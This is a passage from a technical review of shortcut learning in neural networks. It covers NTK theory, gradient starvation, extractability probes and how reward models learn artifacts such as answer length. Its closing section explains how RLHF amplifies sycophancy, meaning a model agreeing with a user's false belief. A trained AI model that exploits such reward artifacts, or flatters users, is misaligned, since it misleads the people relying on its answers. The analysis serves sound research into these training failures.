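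For nonlinear networks, theorists use the *neural tangent kernel*. For any two inputs, it measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so one can calculate how training will go. The calculation splits the labels into separate patterns across the training examples, each of which the network learns at its own speed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the standard formula for the error that remains in pattern i after training for time t:

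error_i(t) = e^(−r λ_i t) × error_i(0)

Here r is the learning rate and λ_i is the pattern's *eigenvalue*, which the kernel determines. The formula holds for squared-error loss and a network whose output starts at zero. In a linear model, a cue ten times as large as another has an eigenvalue 100 times as large. When training has removed 99 percent of the error in the larger cue's pattern, it has removed less than 5 percent of the error in the smaller cue's pattern.

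The formula explains which cue the network learns first, but not why it would still rely on that cue at the end, because given enough time the network learns every pattern with an eigenvalue above zero. Learning speed does affect the final result when two cues always have the same value, since any error that one cue removes is no longer there for the other to correct. A linear model that starts from zero then divides its output between the cues in proportion to their squared amplifications. If one cue's amplification is eight times the other's, that cue accounts for 64/65 of the output, or about 98 percent. If the cues sometimes disagree, a linear model usually has a single best solution and eventually reaches it, whatever the size of the cues.

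Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to compare linear and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that amplification creates no bias in the linear network. The ReLU network's output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification (α) and distance of the class centres from zero (μ). By this rule, the ReLU network is more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature with 0.90 once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's, because μ is about 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature.

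This theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative with respect to amplification, so very small changes in amplification should hardly matter. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with an approximation and assumes that examples of the same class are almost identical.

Lim and colleagues question that last assumption, because examples of the same class vary a lot in real data. They studied shortcuts caused by unequal numbers of examples rather than by size, and found that even a linear network can rely on these after training ends. In their simplest case, the examples form clusters whose centres lie in unrelated directions, all at distance 1 from the origin. The final weight on a cluster's direction is π / (V + π), where π is the cluster's share of the examples and V is the average variance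 within clusters.

Suppose the shortcut works in two clusters that each contain 45 percent of the examples, and two clusters of conflict cases each contain 5 percent. With a variance of 0.5 within each cluster, the weights are 0.47 for directions from the large clusters and 0.09 for those from the small ones, so the large clusters have about five times the influence. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, which are almost equal. Variation within clusters therefore makes it harder to fit a small group as closely as a large one.

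This doesn't contradict the theorem that linear networks have no bias, because the two papers use different standards. Hermann and colleagues compared the network with the best rule for their data, so bias in their sense is a failure to find that rule. The weights that Lim and colleagues calculated are the best linear fit for the training data, but developers wouldn't want that fit because it does badly when conflict cases become common.

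Lim and colleagues also measured how closely different labels matched the fast patterns in a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and on photographs of faces, shortcut labels matched them better than the true labels did. But they had chosen these shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so they already knew the network tended to predict them. A more convincing test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner that correlated with the label. As they enlarged the patch from one pixel to seven by seven, it matched the fast patterns more closely.

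### What the first cue leaves for the second

Hermann and colleagues trained their networks with squared-error loss. Most classifiers instead use the *logistic loss* (or cross-entropy, its multi-class version), as do Bradley-Terry reward models. This loss adds a form of competition between the cues over time.

A classifier's *margin*, m, is how strongly its output favours the right label. It is negative if the output favours the wrong one. For a reward model, it is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected answer. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength of the push that an example gives to the network is

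σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The push is 0.5 at the start, when the margin m is 0, and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4.

Suppose a reward model learns length first and comes to score the long answer in each pair 4 points above the short one. If the long answer is also always the correct one, the model now gives each human verdict a probability of 98 percent. Correctness is still as good a cue as it was at the start, and learning it could raise this probability further. But the training signal for learning it is now about 28 times weaker (0.5 divided by 0.018), because the model already gets these examples right using length.

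Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They found that a cue present in every example of a class slowed the learning of a cue present in only some of them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. They defined the strength of a cue through the neural tangent kernel and proved that when two cues overlap slightly, strengthening the stronger one reduces how much the trained network responds to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes, two cues and a very wide network with a penalty on large weights. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this notion of strength combines predictivity and availability, so the result doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

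Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. In one version no straight line separates the crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation all failed to help.

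A penalty on large outputs, which the researchers call *spectral decoupling*, did help the network learn a curved boundary again. In their theory, the penalty stops learning one cue from interfering with learning another. They also note that starvation can be useful. If the dominant cue still works after training, ignoring weaker cues may keep a network from fitting accidental patterns in the training data.

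Lim and colleagues show that large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. In a linear network, making this penalty stronger moves the boundary towards the one that squared-error loss would produce. Squared-error loss doesn't reward ever-larger margins, but its boundary can still depend mainly on the shortcut when the groups are unequal. Starvation is therefore only one of the causes.

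### When the harder cue comes later

The 28-fold reduction assumes that the first cue is right in every example. In a conflict case, the first cue subtracts 4 from the margin instead of adding 4, so the push rises to 0.982, almost twice its starting value. A few conflict cases can therefore supply much of the signal for learning the second cue.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much signal remains. They assume that the core feature is always right, that the shortcut is right in a share p of examples, and that part of the network has already learned to make the best use of the shortcut. That part then gives the shortcut a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds weight for a cue of that predictivity. At this margin, the signal for the core feature is

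4p(1 − p)

times what it would be without the shortcut. The formula follows directly from the pushes. A share p of examples push with strength 1 − p, and the remaining 1 − p push with strength p, which gives a total of 2p(1 − p), compared with 0.5 at the start.

| Shortcut is right in | Margin from the shortcut | Signal for the core feature | Times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of examples | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
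| 90% | 2.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.040 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.0040 | 250 |

In Yang and colleagues' data, colour was right 99.5 percent of the time, so the signal would be about 50 times weaker. It reaches zero only in a perfect tie. This may also explain why adding conflict cases helps most when they are rare, since raising their share from 0.1 to 1 percent makes the signal ten times stronger.

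To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on lists of inputs that were each +1 or −1. Each cue was a *parity*, the product of a chosen set of inputs. A parity of two inputs is an XOR. Parities become much harder to learn as the set grows, because no smaller group of the set's inputs helps predict the answer. At the start of training, each input added to the set weakens the gradient by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the total number of inputs. In one typical experiment, the shortcut was a parity of four inputs and the core feature was a parity of ten.

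The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more predictive. The slowdown was small until the shortcut's predictivity passed a threshold, and then grew sharply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. But the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99 percent of the time.

However, they had an unlimited supply of new examples. With a limited number, which is closer to what developers face, the delay led to worse final performance. A network that sees the same few conflict cases repeatedly may also memorise them instead of learning the feature that explains them.

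*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves what happens in such a case from the first training step onwards. The inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, and the third is a shortcut that matches the label except in a small share of conflict cases. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on new examples with the logistic loss. Earlier work had shown how long such a network takes to learn the XOR without a shortcut.

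The shortcut has an advantage from the beginning because the third input is correlated with the label by itself, so the gradient immediately pushes the network towards it. The first two inputs are informative only in combination, so a unit has to respond to both before either helps. Early in training, the network's responses to the shortcut and the XOR both grow exponentially, but the initial push towards the XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, or about ten with d = 100 inputs. Once the shortcut has produced large margins, starvation almost stops the response to the XOR from growing.

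The theorem applies when the frequency of conflict cases falls faster than 1/log(d) as d grows. After about as much training as the network would need to learn the XOR alone, its accuracy approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and 0 percent on conflict cases. Its answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut, even though the XOR would give the right answer every time.

The theorem does not rule out that the network would learn the XOR with more training, and it does not cover the case where the share of conflict cases stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough constant share, several units began to learn the XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified the conflict cases correctly too. The researchers explain this with a simplified model of a single unit, in which the shortcut grows until the conflict cases stop its growth, and then the XOR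 can catch up. In this model, the XOR grows about four times more slowly with 1 percent of conflict cases than with 10 percent.

In both papers, a strong shortcut continued to affect the output after the network learned the core feature. The networks formed a separate group of units for each cue. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the network gradually stopped using the shortcut only when the shortcut was weakly predictive, at around 60 percent. A strong shortcut remained because using both cues can still lower the loss a little when the core feature alone doesn't make the network's predictions completely confident.

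The order of learning isn't always clear either. Some methods for removing shortcuts stop training early, treat the examples the network gets wrong as conflict cases, and give them more weight. This works if the network has learned the shortcut and little else by that point. Qiu and colleagues built a counterexample from *staircase* functions, which a network can learn in small steps because each part makes the next one easier to learn. Networks learned the core feature and the shortcut at the same time, and their early mistakes didn't reliably identify the conflict cases.

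### Whether the losing cue is lost

A network that follows the shortcut in every conflict case may still have learned the core feature. A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. If the core feature is among them but has a small weight, *last-layer retraining* can recover it. This method, which Ye and colleagues used, refits only the last layer's weights on data where the shortcut is useless.

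Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using the kind of data that Shah and colleagues had used. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, an image from one of three harder pairs: the digits 7 and 9, a coat and a dress, or a car and a truck. The core feature always predicted the label correctly, and the shortcut did so in 95, 99 or 100 percent of the training pictures. They trained the network from scratch, so it could not have learned the core feature in pretraining.

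When the shortcut was right every time, the network had 0 percent accuracy on the worst group of test pictures, as Shah and colleagues would have predicted. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the shortcut was right 95 or 99 percent of the time, retraining worked for all three pairs and came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the shortcut.

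So "ignored" can mean either that a cue doesn't affect the network's answers or that the network holds no information about it. Shah and colleagues showed that changing the complex cue did not change the network's answers, but Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the network often still contained information about it. The Kirichenko results also fit the theory fairly well, since a few cases where the cues conflict should be enough to keep the core feature growing, while a tie with a much simpler cue is the hardest case.

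Finding a feature in a trained network doesn't prove that the network learned it during training, because Hermann and Lampinen could read colour, shape and texture even from networks with random parameters. A further comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues did indicate that their network had learned something about the core feature. But Hermann and Lampinen also found that some losing cues became harder to read during training, and Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks can suppress a predictive feature in some data sets. Ye and colleagues showed that noise can also limit recovery when core features are noisier than the shortcut.

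The separate groups of units help explain why retraining works. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining mainly reduced the last layer's weights on the shortcut's units relative to those on the core feature's units. Retraining can't recover a feature that the earlier layers barely represent, which is probably the situation in LaBonte and Muthukumar's extreme case, where the network's response to the XOR hardly grows beyond its random starting value.

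Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied last-layer retraining to a wider range of photographs, medical scans, satellite images and text. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer of an ordinarily trained network raised accuracy on its worst group from 68.8 to 91.1 percent. A network trained with a special method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss reached 90.6 percent without retraining and 90 percent with it. Across all the data sets, special training methods improved the result by no more than 1 or 2 points once every network had a retrained last layer. The methods had mostly changed how much weight each feature received, not which features the network had learned.

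These networks were pretrained, however, and on Waterbirds the pretraining accounts for most of the result. Izmailov and colleagues took a network that had learned to classify ordinary photographs but had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new last layer, and got 88.2 percent accuracy on the worst group. A larger network, pretrained on a collection that included many of the same bird species, reached 94 percent the same way, and training all its layers on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3 percent. On the other data sets, training all the layers improved the features more. But networks that started from random parameters did much worse than pretrained ones on both Waterbirds and the satellite images, even after last-layer retraining.

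## What a pretrained language model already finds easy to detect

Izmailov and colleagues' pretrained networks could recognise birds before training on Waterbirds. Language models can likewise detect some features before fine-tuning, and this affects which cues are easy to learn. For example, a network with random parameters struggles to learn an XOR of its inputs. But if earlier training has produced a unit that computes the XOR, the network can learn to predict the label from that unit about as fast as from any single input.

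Learning to predict text makes many properties of language easy for a model to detect. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", it helps to know that the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. Finding the subject from the raw words takes a complicated computation, but a pretrained model already does most of it, so fine-tuning only has to use the result. Other properties may be very hard for a pretrained model to detect, even if they are simple to compute, because they rarely help to predict the next word. An example is whether a sentence has an even number of spaces, which a one-line program can check.

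*Extractability* is how easily a model can use a cue given what it learned in pretraining. Unlike availability, which depends on the form of the input, extractability depends on the particular model, so researchers have to measure it.

### Measuring extractability

Researchers usually test how easy a cue is to detect with a *probe*, a classifier that learns to detect the cue from a model's activations (the numbers its units compute for a given text). The probe's accuracy alone can hide large differences in how hard cues are to learn. With enough examples, a probe may detect almost perfectly both whether a sentence contains the word "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", even though the second takes much longer to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that includes this effort.

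Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same 1,000 sentences, but only the sender knows which of them contain the cue. The sender transmits these yes-or-no labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label, because the receiver can only guess. Both then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of q, sending that label costs

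−log₂(q)

bits. This is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when q is 0.99. The *minimum description length*, or MDL, is the total cost of all the labels. A low MDL means that the classifier became accurate after few examples, so the cue is highly extractable. The table compares two invented cues.

| Labels sent | Easy cue: typical q | Bits | Hard cue: typical q | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
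| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.6 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.8 | 64 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **113** | | **247** |

Final accuracy would be the same for both cues, but the hard one requires more than twice as many bits. If the hard cue is the intended feature (t, for "target") and the easy one is a shortcut (s, for "spurious"), their relative extractability is MDL(s)/MDL(t) = 113/247, or 0.46. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

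*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio to explain why BERT, an early language model, relied on a worse cue even though it had the information it needed. After being fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Shared words pointed to the right answer in only 90 percent of the training examples that had them. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90 percent accuracy.

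The researchers fine-tuned several models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 data sets, each pairing a grammar rule that always gave the right label with a shortcut such as sentence length, tense or a negation word. They varied the share of training sentences that had the shortcut but broke the rule, and recorded the smallest share at which a model became nearly perfect.

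Models needed fewer of these conflict cases when the rule was more extractable relative to the shortcut. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. This relative extractability usually predicted the result better than the extractability of either cue alone. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, models followed it even if the shortcut matched every training label. They could fail to use a rule that was much harder to extract, although BERT and T5 learned every rule when there was no competing shortcut.

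Lovering and colleagues point out that this doesn't show extractability *causes* a model to use a cue. They suggest testing for causation by first training a model on another task that makes the intended feature easier to extract. *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes similar evidence from outside grammar. In earlier work, the extractability of gender predicted how much gender bias language models showed when classifying biographies or working out whom a pronoun refers to.

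### The same test with reinforcement learning

Lovering and colleagues gave their models correct labels. In reinforcement learning, a model has to discover which behaviour earns reward, so the same pattern might not hold. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether it does. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

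Each prompt was the beginning of a film review with a short prefix, and GPT-2 wrote the next 48 tokens. If the prefix had the intended feature, the model was supposed to continue positively, and otherwise negatively. A second model, M, scored how positive the whole text was. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the reward was

R(x, y) = M(x + y) if the intended feature is present, and −M(x + y) if it is absent

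rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In one task, for example, the intended feature was a high rating, such as "8/10", and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating.

A fraction p of the training prompts had the shortcut without the intended feature. Half of the rest had both cues and half had neither, so no training prompt had only the intended feature. The researchers tried p values of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and tested each trained model on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the smallest p at which the model earned high reward on prompts with only the shortcut.

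| Intended feature | Shortcut | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film", not "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign, placed first | 1.33 | 0 |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 1.58 | 0 |
| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0 |

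The first and last rows use the same two cues with their roles reversed. This control shows that the result depends on which cue is rewarded, not just on the prompts being odd. The training set had 24,576 prompts, so the three nonzero values of p correspond to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 conflict cases. The thresholds are rough because the researchers tried only five values of p. The threshold for the rating task, for instance, could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.05.

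The value of 0.5 for counting spaces probably makes the result look better than it was. At p = 0.5, only a quarter of the training prompts have the intended feature, so a model that always writes negatively is right three times out of four. It also gets every prompt with only the shortcut right, because a negative continuation is correct there. Cruz and colleagues found that reward on prompts with both cues fell sharply in this task, and they suggest that the model had learned to write negatively whatever the prompt. Lovering and colleagues had seen a similar but much smaller effect in supervised training.

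The models also often failed on prompts with only the intended feature. More conflict cases helped in the rating task, and when the intended feature was the dash, the model did well even at p = 0. In most of the other tasks, adding conflict cases didn't reliably help. This makes sense because the training data also fit the rule "write positively only when both cues are present". Conflict cases show that the shortcut isn't enough to earn reward, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. The model may also have treated the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases, without learning any general rule.

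The main pattern held in a larger GPT-2 and in a version of the task that used toxicity instead of sentiment. It also held in a small transformer trained on strings of digits and rewarded for writing either rising or falling sequences. When the two cues were equally extractable, this model earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward with 10 percent conflict cases. When the intended feature was whether the first and last digits matched, with a ratio of 0.29, 10 percent was not enough to reach that level.

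The evidence is still limited. The main experiment used only six pairs of cues, and its results leave out runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither cue. Both cues were in the prompt, so the experiment shows which one the model used to decide when to write positively, but not which of two rewarded properties of its own answers a model would learn to produce.

### Thirty-seven features compared

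A 2026 study of *feature strength* compared a much wider range of cues. It used 37 properties of a passage, each with two possible values. Some were about form, such as whether the passage was in Spanish or English, and others were about style, such as whether it was confident or hedged. Some were artificial marks, such as the word "walnut" inserted once. The safety-relevant properties included making a false claim, giving harmful advice, and going along with a user's mistake.

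For each pair of properties, the researchers built two classes that differed in both, such as Spanish code and English prose. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to label one class X and the other Y, then tested it on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. In this example the model sorted by language. The researchers could build 663 pairs this way. They also ran each pair with the combinations swapped, training on Spanish prose and English code in this example, which made 1,326 contests in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right properties.

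The result of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows one feature over the other in the conflict cases. The researchers then gave every feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

result of A against B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

as closely as possible across all contests. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. If language had a strength of 6 and code a strength of 2, the predicted log-odds would be 4, so the classifier would follow language with about 98 percent probability.

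One number per feature, its strength, predicted most of the results. The researchers left out one pair of features at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs, and used them to predict which feature would win in the missing pair. They were right for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with probes. With fine-tuning, if A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C in 98.4 percent of cases, so there were few cycles that a single number can't account for, such as code beating language but losing to a feature that language beats.

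The strongest features included language and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with digits throughout the text. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So if developers train a classifier on examples in which the lies share a writing style, the classifier will probably learn the style. Correctness, the intended feature for the assistant that answers factual questions, is close to the study's distinction between true and false passages. But the 37 features did not include length, so the ranking doesn't show how correctness compares with it.

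Making the weaker feature more obvious helped only a little. In one test, every sentence in the lying passages was absurdly false. One passage claimed that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. A model that had learned to sort by emotional tone still classified that passage by its flat tone, with log-odds of 5.6 (about 270 to 1). Across all features, making the weaker feature more intense shifted fine-tuned models towards it by an average of 3.7 in log-odds. This reversed the result for 58 percent of the pairs that were nearly tied, but pairs with a clear winner had margins of 10 to 30.

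### How far the ranking generalises

A ranking from one small model would be of limited use to developers, so the researchers repeated 100 of the pairs in four other models, from three families and with up to 32 billion parameters. Rankings based on probes were almost identical to the original, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Rankings based on fine-tuning were less stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92, the lowest for the largest model.

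The ranking also carried over to other kinds of training, though the researchers checked this with an earlier set of 21 features. When they trained a reward model on preferences in which quality and style went together, it learned the same style features that had won the classification contests. They also taught models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. When one feature was clearly stronger, the behaviour followed the same feature as the classifier. On a scale from −1 to 1, the behaviour matched the classifier's choice at 0.81 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.80 with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

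The training method may still matter. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a third method on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with spurious correlations at 10 or 90 percent. No method was best in every case. The DPO comparison in the feature-strength study covered only perfect correlations between clearly unequal features, where changing the method is least likely to change which feature the model learns. That study also didn't include reinforcement learning, so the GPT-2 experiments are still the more direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

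A single score for how easy each feature is to detect doesn't explain some results. The model learned mood when it was trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the passages were confident and sad or hedged and happy. The researchers couldn't explain why. Results were also unstable when the two features were nearly tied. About 40 percent of these fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost everything, and in others, training again on the same data changed which feature the model learned. Developers can also change the outcome by adding examples where the two features conflict or by naming the intended feature in the prompt.

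People designed the experiments, but AI agents carried out most of the work and sometimes misread their instructions. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, although an automated reviewer checked the work and the researchers spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers. The researchers worried most about the pipeline that generated the passages. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80 percent chance of being right. The broad ranking of features seems fairly safe because it reappeared often, but the exact position of any one feature is much less certain.

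### Why a probe and a fine-tuned model can disagree

Probes and fine-tuning often ranked the features differently, with a correlation of only 0.63. For the main type of probe, which reads the model's activations averaged over the whole passage, a short calculation explains most of the result. Suppose feature A moves the average activations by a vector **a** in one direction or the other, and feature B moves them by **b**. The two training classes are then centred at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, measured from the midpoint. A simple probe scores passages along the line between the centres, which has the direction **a** + **b**. A conflict case has A's positive value and B's negative one, so it lies at **a** − **b**, and its score is

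(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. Squared size also mattered in linear models, but there it was the cue's size in the input, whereas here it is the size pretraining gave the feature inside the model.

Fine-tuning can change how the model processes the passage. A single "walnut" among hundreds of words hardly affects the average activations, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it. The artificial marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average would suggest. Probes that used only the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer, matched the fine-tuning results more closely. A feature's effect on these activations had a correlation of 0.85 with its fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for the passage average. The researchers think attention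 to isolated marks may explain the gap, but they couldn't confirm it.

The word "probe" needs care here, because Lovering and colleagues let all the language model's parameters change when they measured MDL, which made their measure a kind of fine-tuning. That may be part of why it predicted fine-tuned behaviour so well. A developer who trains a small classifier on frozen activations could get a rather different ranking.

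### Whether more pretraining favours the intended feature

More pretraining should make complicated features easier to extract. A cue such as a particular word is already easy to extract early on and has little room to improve, so the ratio should shift in favour of the intended feature. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the classic test of this in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

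Each model was fine-tuned on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contained "the", both predicted every label. In separate tests without a competing cue, most models could learn all the features, and only those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble with two of the grammatical ones. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) likewise found that the description length of grammatical features falls early as pretraining data grows.

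But being able to detect a grammatical feature did not lead the models to prefer it. With no conflict cases in training, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the 30-billion-word model followed the grammatical feature with some regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer conflict cases to switch to the grammatical feature. The 1-billion-word model switched when conflict cases made up between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the training data, and the 10- and 100-million-word models switched at between 0.3 and 1 percent. The 1-million-word model never switched completely.

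The results depended heavily on the surface feature. Even without conflict cases, most models relied more on grammar than on sentence length, although counting words is trivial for a computer. But they relied much more on title-style capitalisation than on grammar. The length result is mildly encouraging for the assistant, but the tests used single sentences, and correctness is a much more complicated feature than the form of a verb. Warstadt and colleagues expected features that depend on meaning and knowledge of the world to need still more data.

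Later evidence suggests that pretraining on far more text doesn't reliably make a model follow grammar over surface features. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on small amounts of text, includes results for Llama 2 on six of these pairs of features. On a scale from −1 for always following the surface feature to 1 for always following grammar, Llama 2 averaged −0.24, and the public RoBERTa averaged −0.37. Scores varied widely between pairs. Llama 2 scored 0.93 when the choice was between the presence of "the" and the subtle grammatical distinction between "eager to sleep" and "likely to sleep". It scored −0.96 when the choice was between the form of the main verb and whether "the" came before "a". The organisers had removed sentences with unfamiliar words from the test, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

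The feature-strength study repeated its safety-relevant contests with Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters as the study's main model. Under fine-tuning, all the safety features were stronger in the larger model. Harmful advice gained the most and became more competitive, while lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference gained less and mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking. The gains were smaller when measured with probes. The larger model is also newer and differs in its training data and methods, so size may not be the only cause.

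*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison closer to ordinary practice. It looks for accidental correlations in the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3, an open family of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three sizes were trained on the same supervised data, in which, for instance, questions in Malay or Indonesian tended to have short answers. The smallest model learned such patterns most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree. Later training with DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the patterns in the 8-billion-parameter model and weakened others, without removing them.

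Murray and colleagues also found that commercial models sometimes respond to the form of a question even when they know the answer. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 13. The researchers couldn't trace the cause because the training data aren't public, but a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the error, since the model gave the right sum.

Larger models may be better at giving up an old association when the evidence contradicts it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports experiments in which the examples in a prompt had reversed labels, with positive reviews labeled negative. On film reviews, small models kept using the usual meaning, while large ones often adopted the reversed rule. The large models learned this rule from the prompt, without any change to their parameters. During pretraining, models often switched back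 and forth between the two rules.

Extractability can also change after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. Before fine-tuning, an explicit verbal cue to the answer left a clear trace in the activations, while more abstract biases left much weaker ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that pretraining lets a model register the explicit cue, and that later training amplifies such cues and changes how they affect its answers. If so, developers who measure extractability only in the pretrained model could underestimate a cue that earlier fine-tuning has strengthened.

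## How artifacts enter a reward model

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model that developers fine-tune to score answers, so it too detects some cues more easily than others. An artifact can become stronger when the reward model learns from people's preferences, and again when the policy learns from the reward model's scores.

### From preferences to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, if judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of winning:

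r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose the longer answer wins 60 percent of 1,000 comparisons, and length is the only property the reward model can detect. Training raises the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones until the model gives the longer answer a 60 percent chance of winning, which happens at a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Below that, the 600 wins push the difference up more than the 400 losses push it down.

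The judges may not care about length at all. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct, the longer answer is the correct one in two thirds of the pairs, and the judges pick the correct answer 80 percent of the time whatever its length. Longer answers then win

2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%

of the comparisons. A reward model that can recognise correct answers will add ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points for correctness and nothing for length. A reward model that can't recognise them will add 0.41 points for length, even though it learned from the same judgments.

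If the judges also systematically err in favour of longer answers, even a reward model that can detect correctness will give length some weight. If it gives 1.39 points for correctness and 0.41 for length, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, compared with 80 percent if it gave length no weight.

### From scores to answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a policy is then optimised against such a score. Their subject is *sycophancy*, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any artifact. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes each answer's probability proportional to

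(its probability under the starting model) × e^(βr)

where β measures how strongly training optimises the reward. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, and long answers score 0.41 higher, the odds of a long answer become 1.5^β to 1.

| β | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

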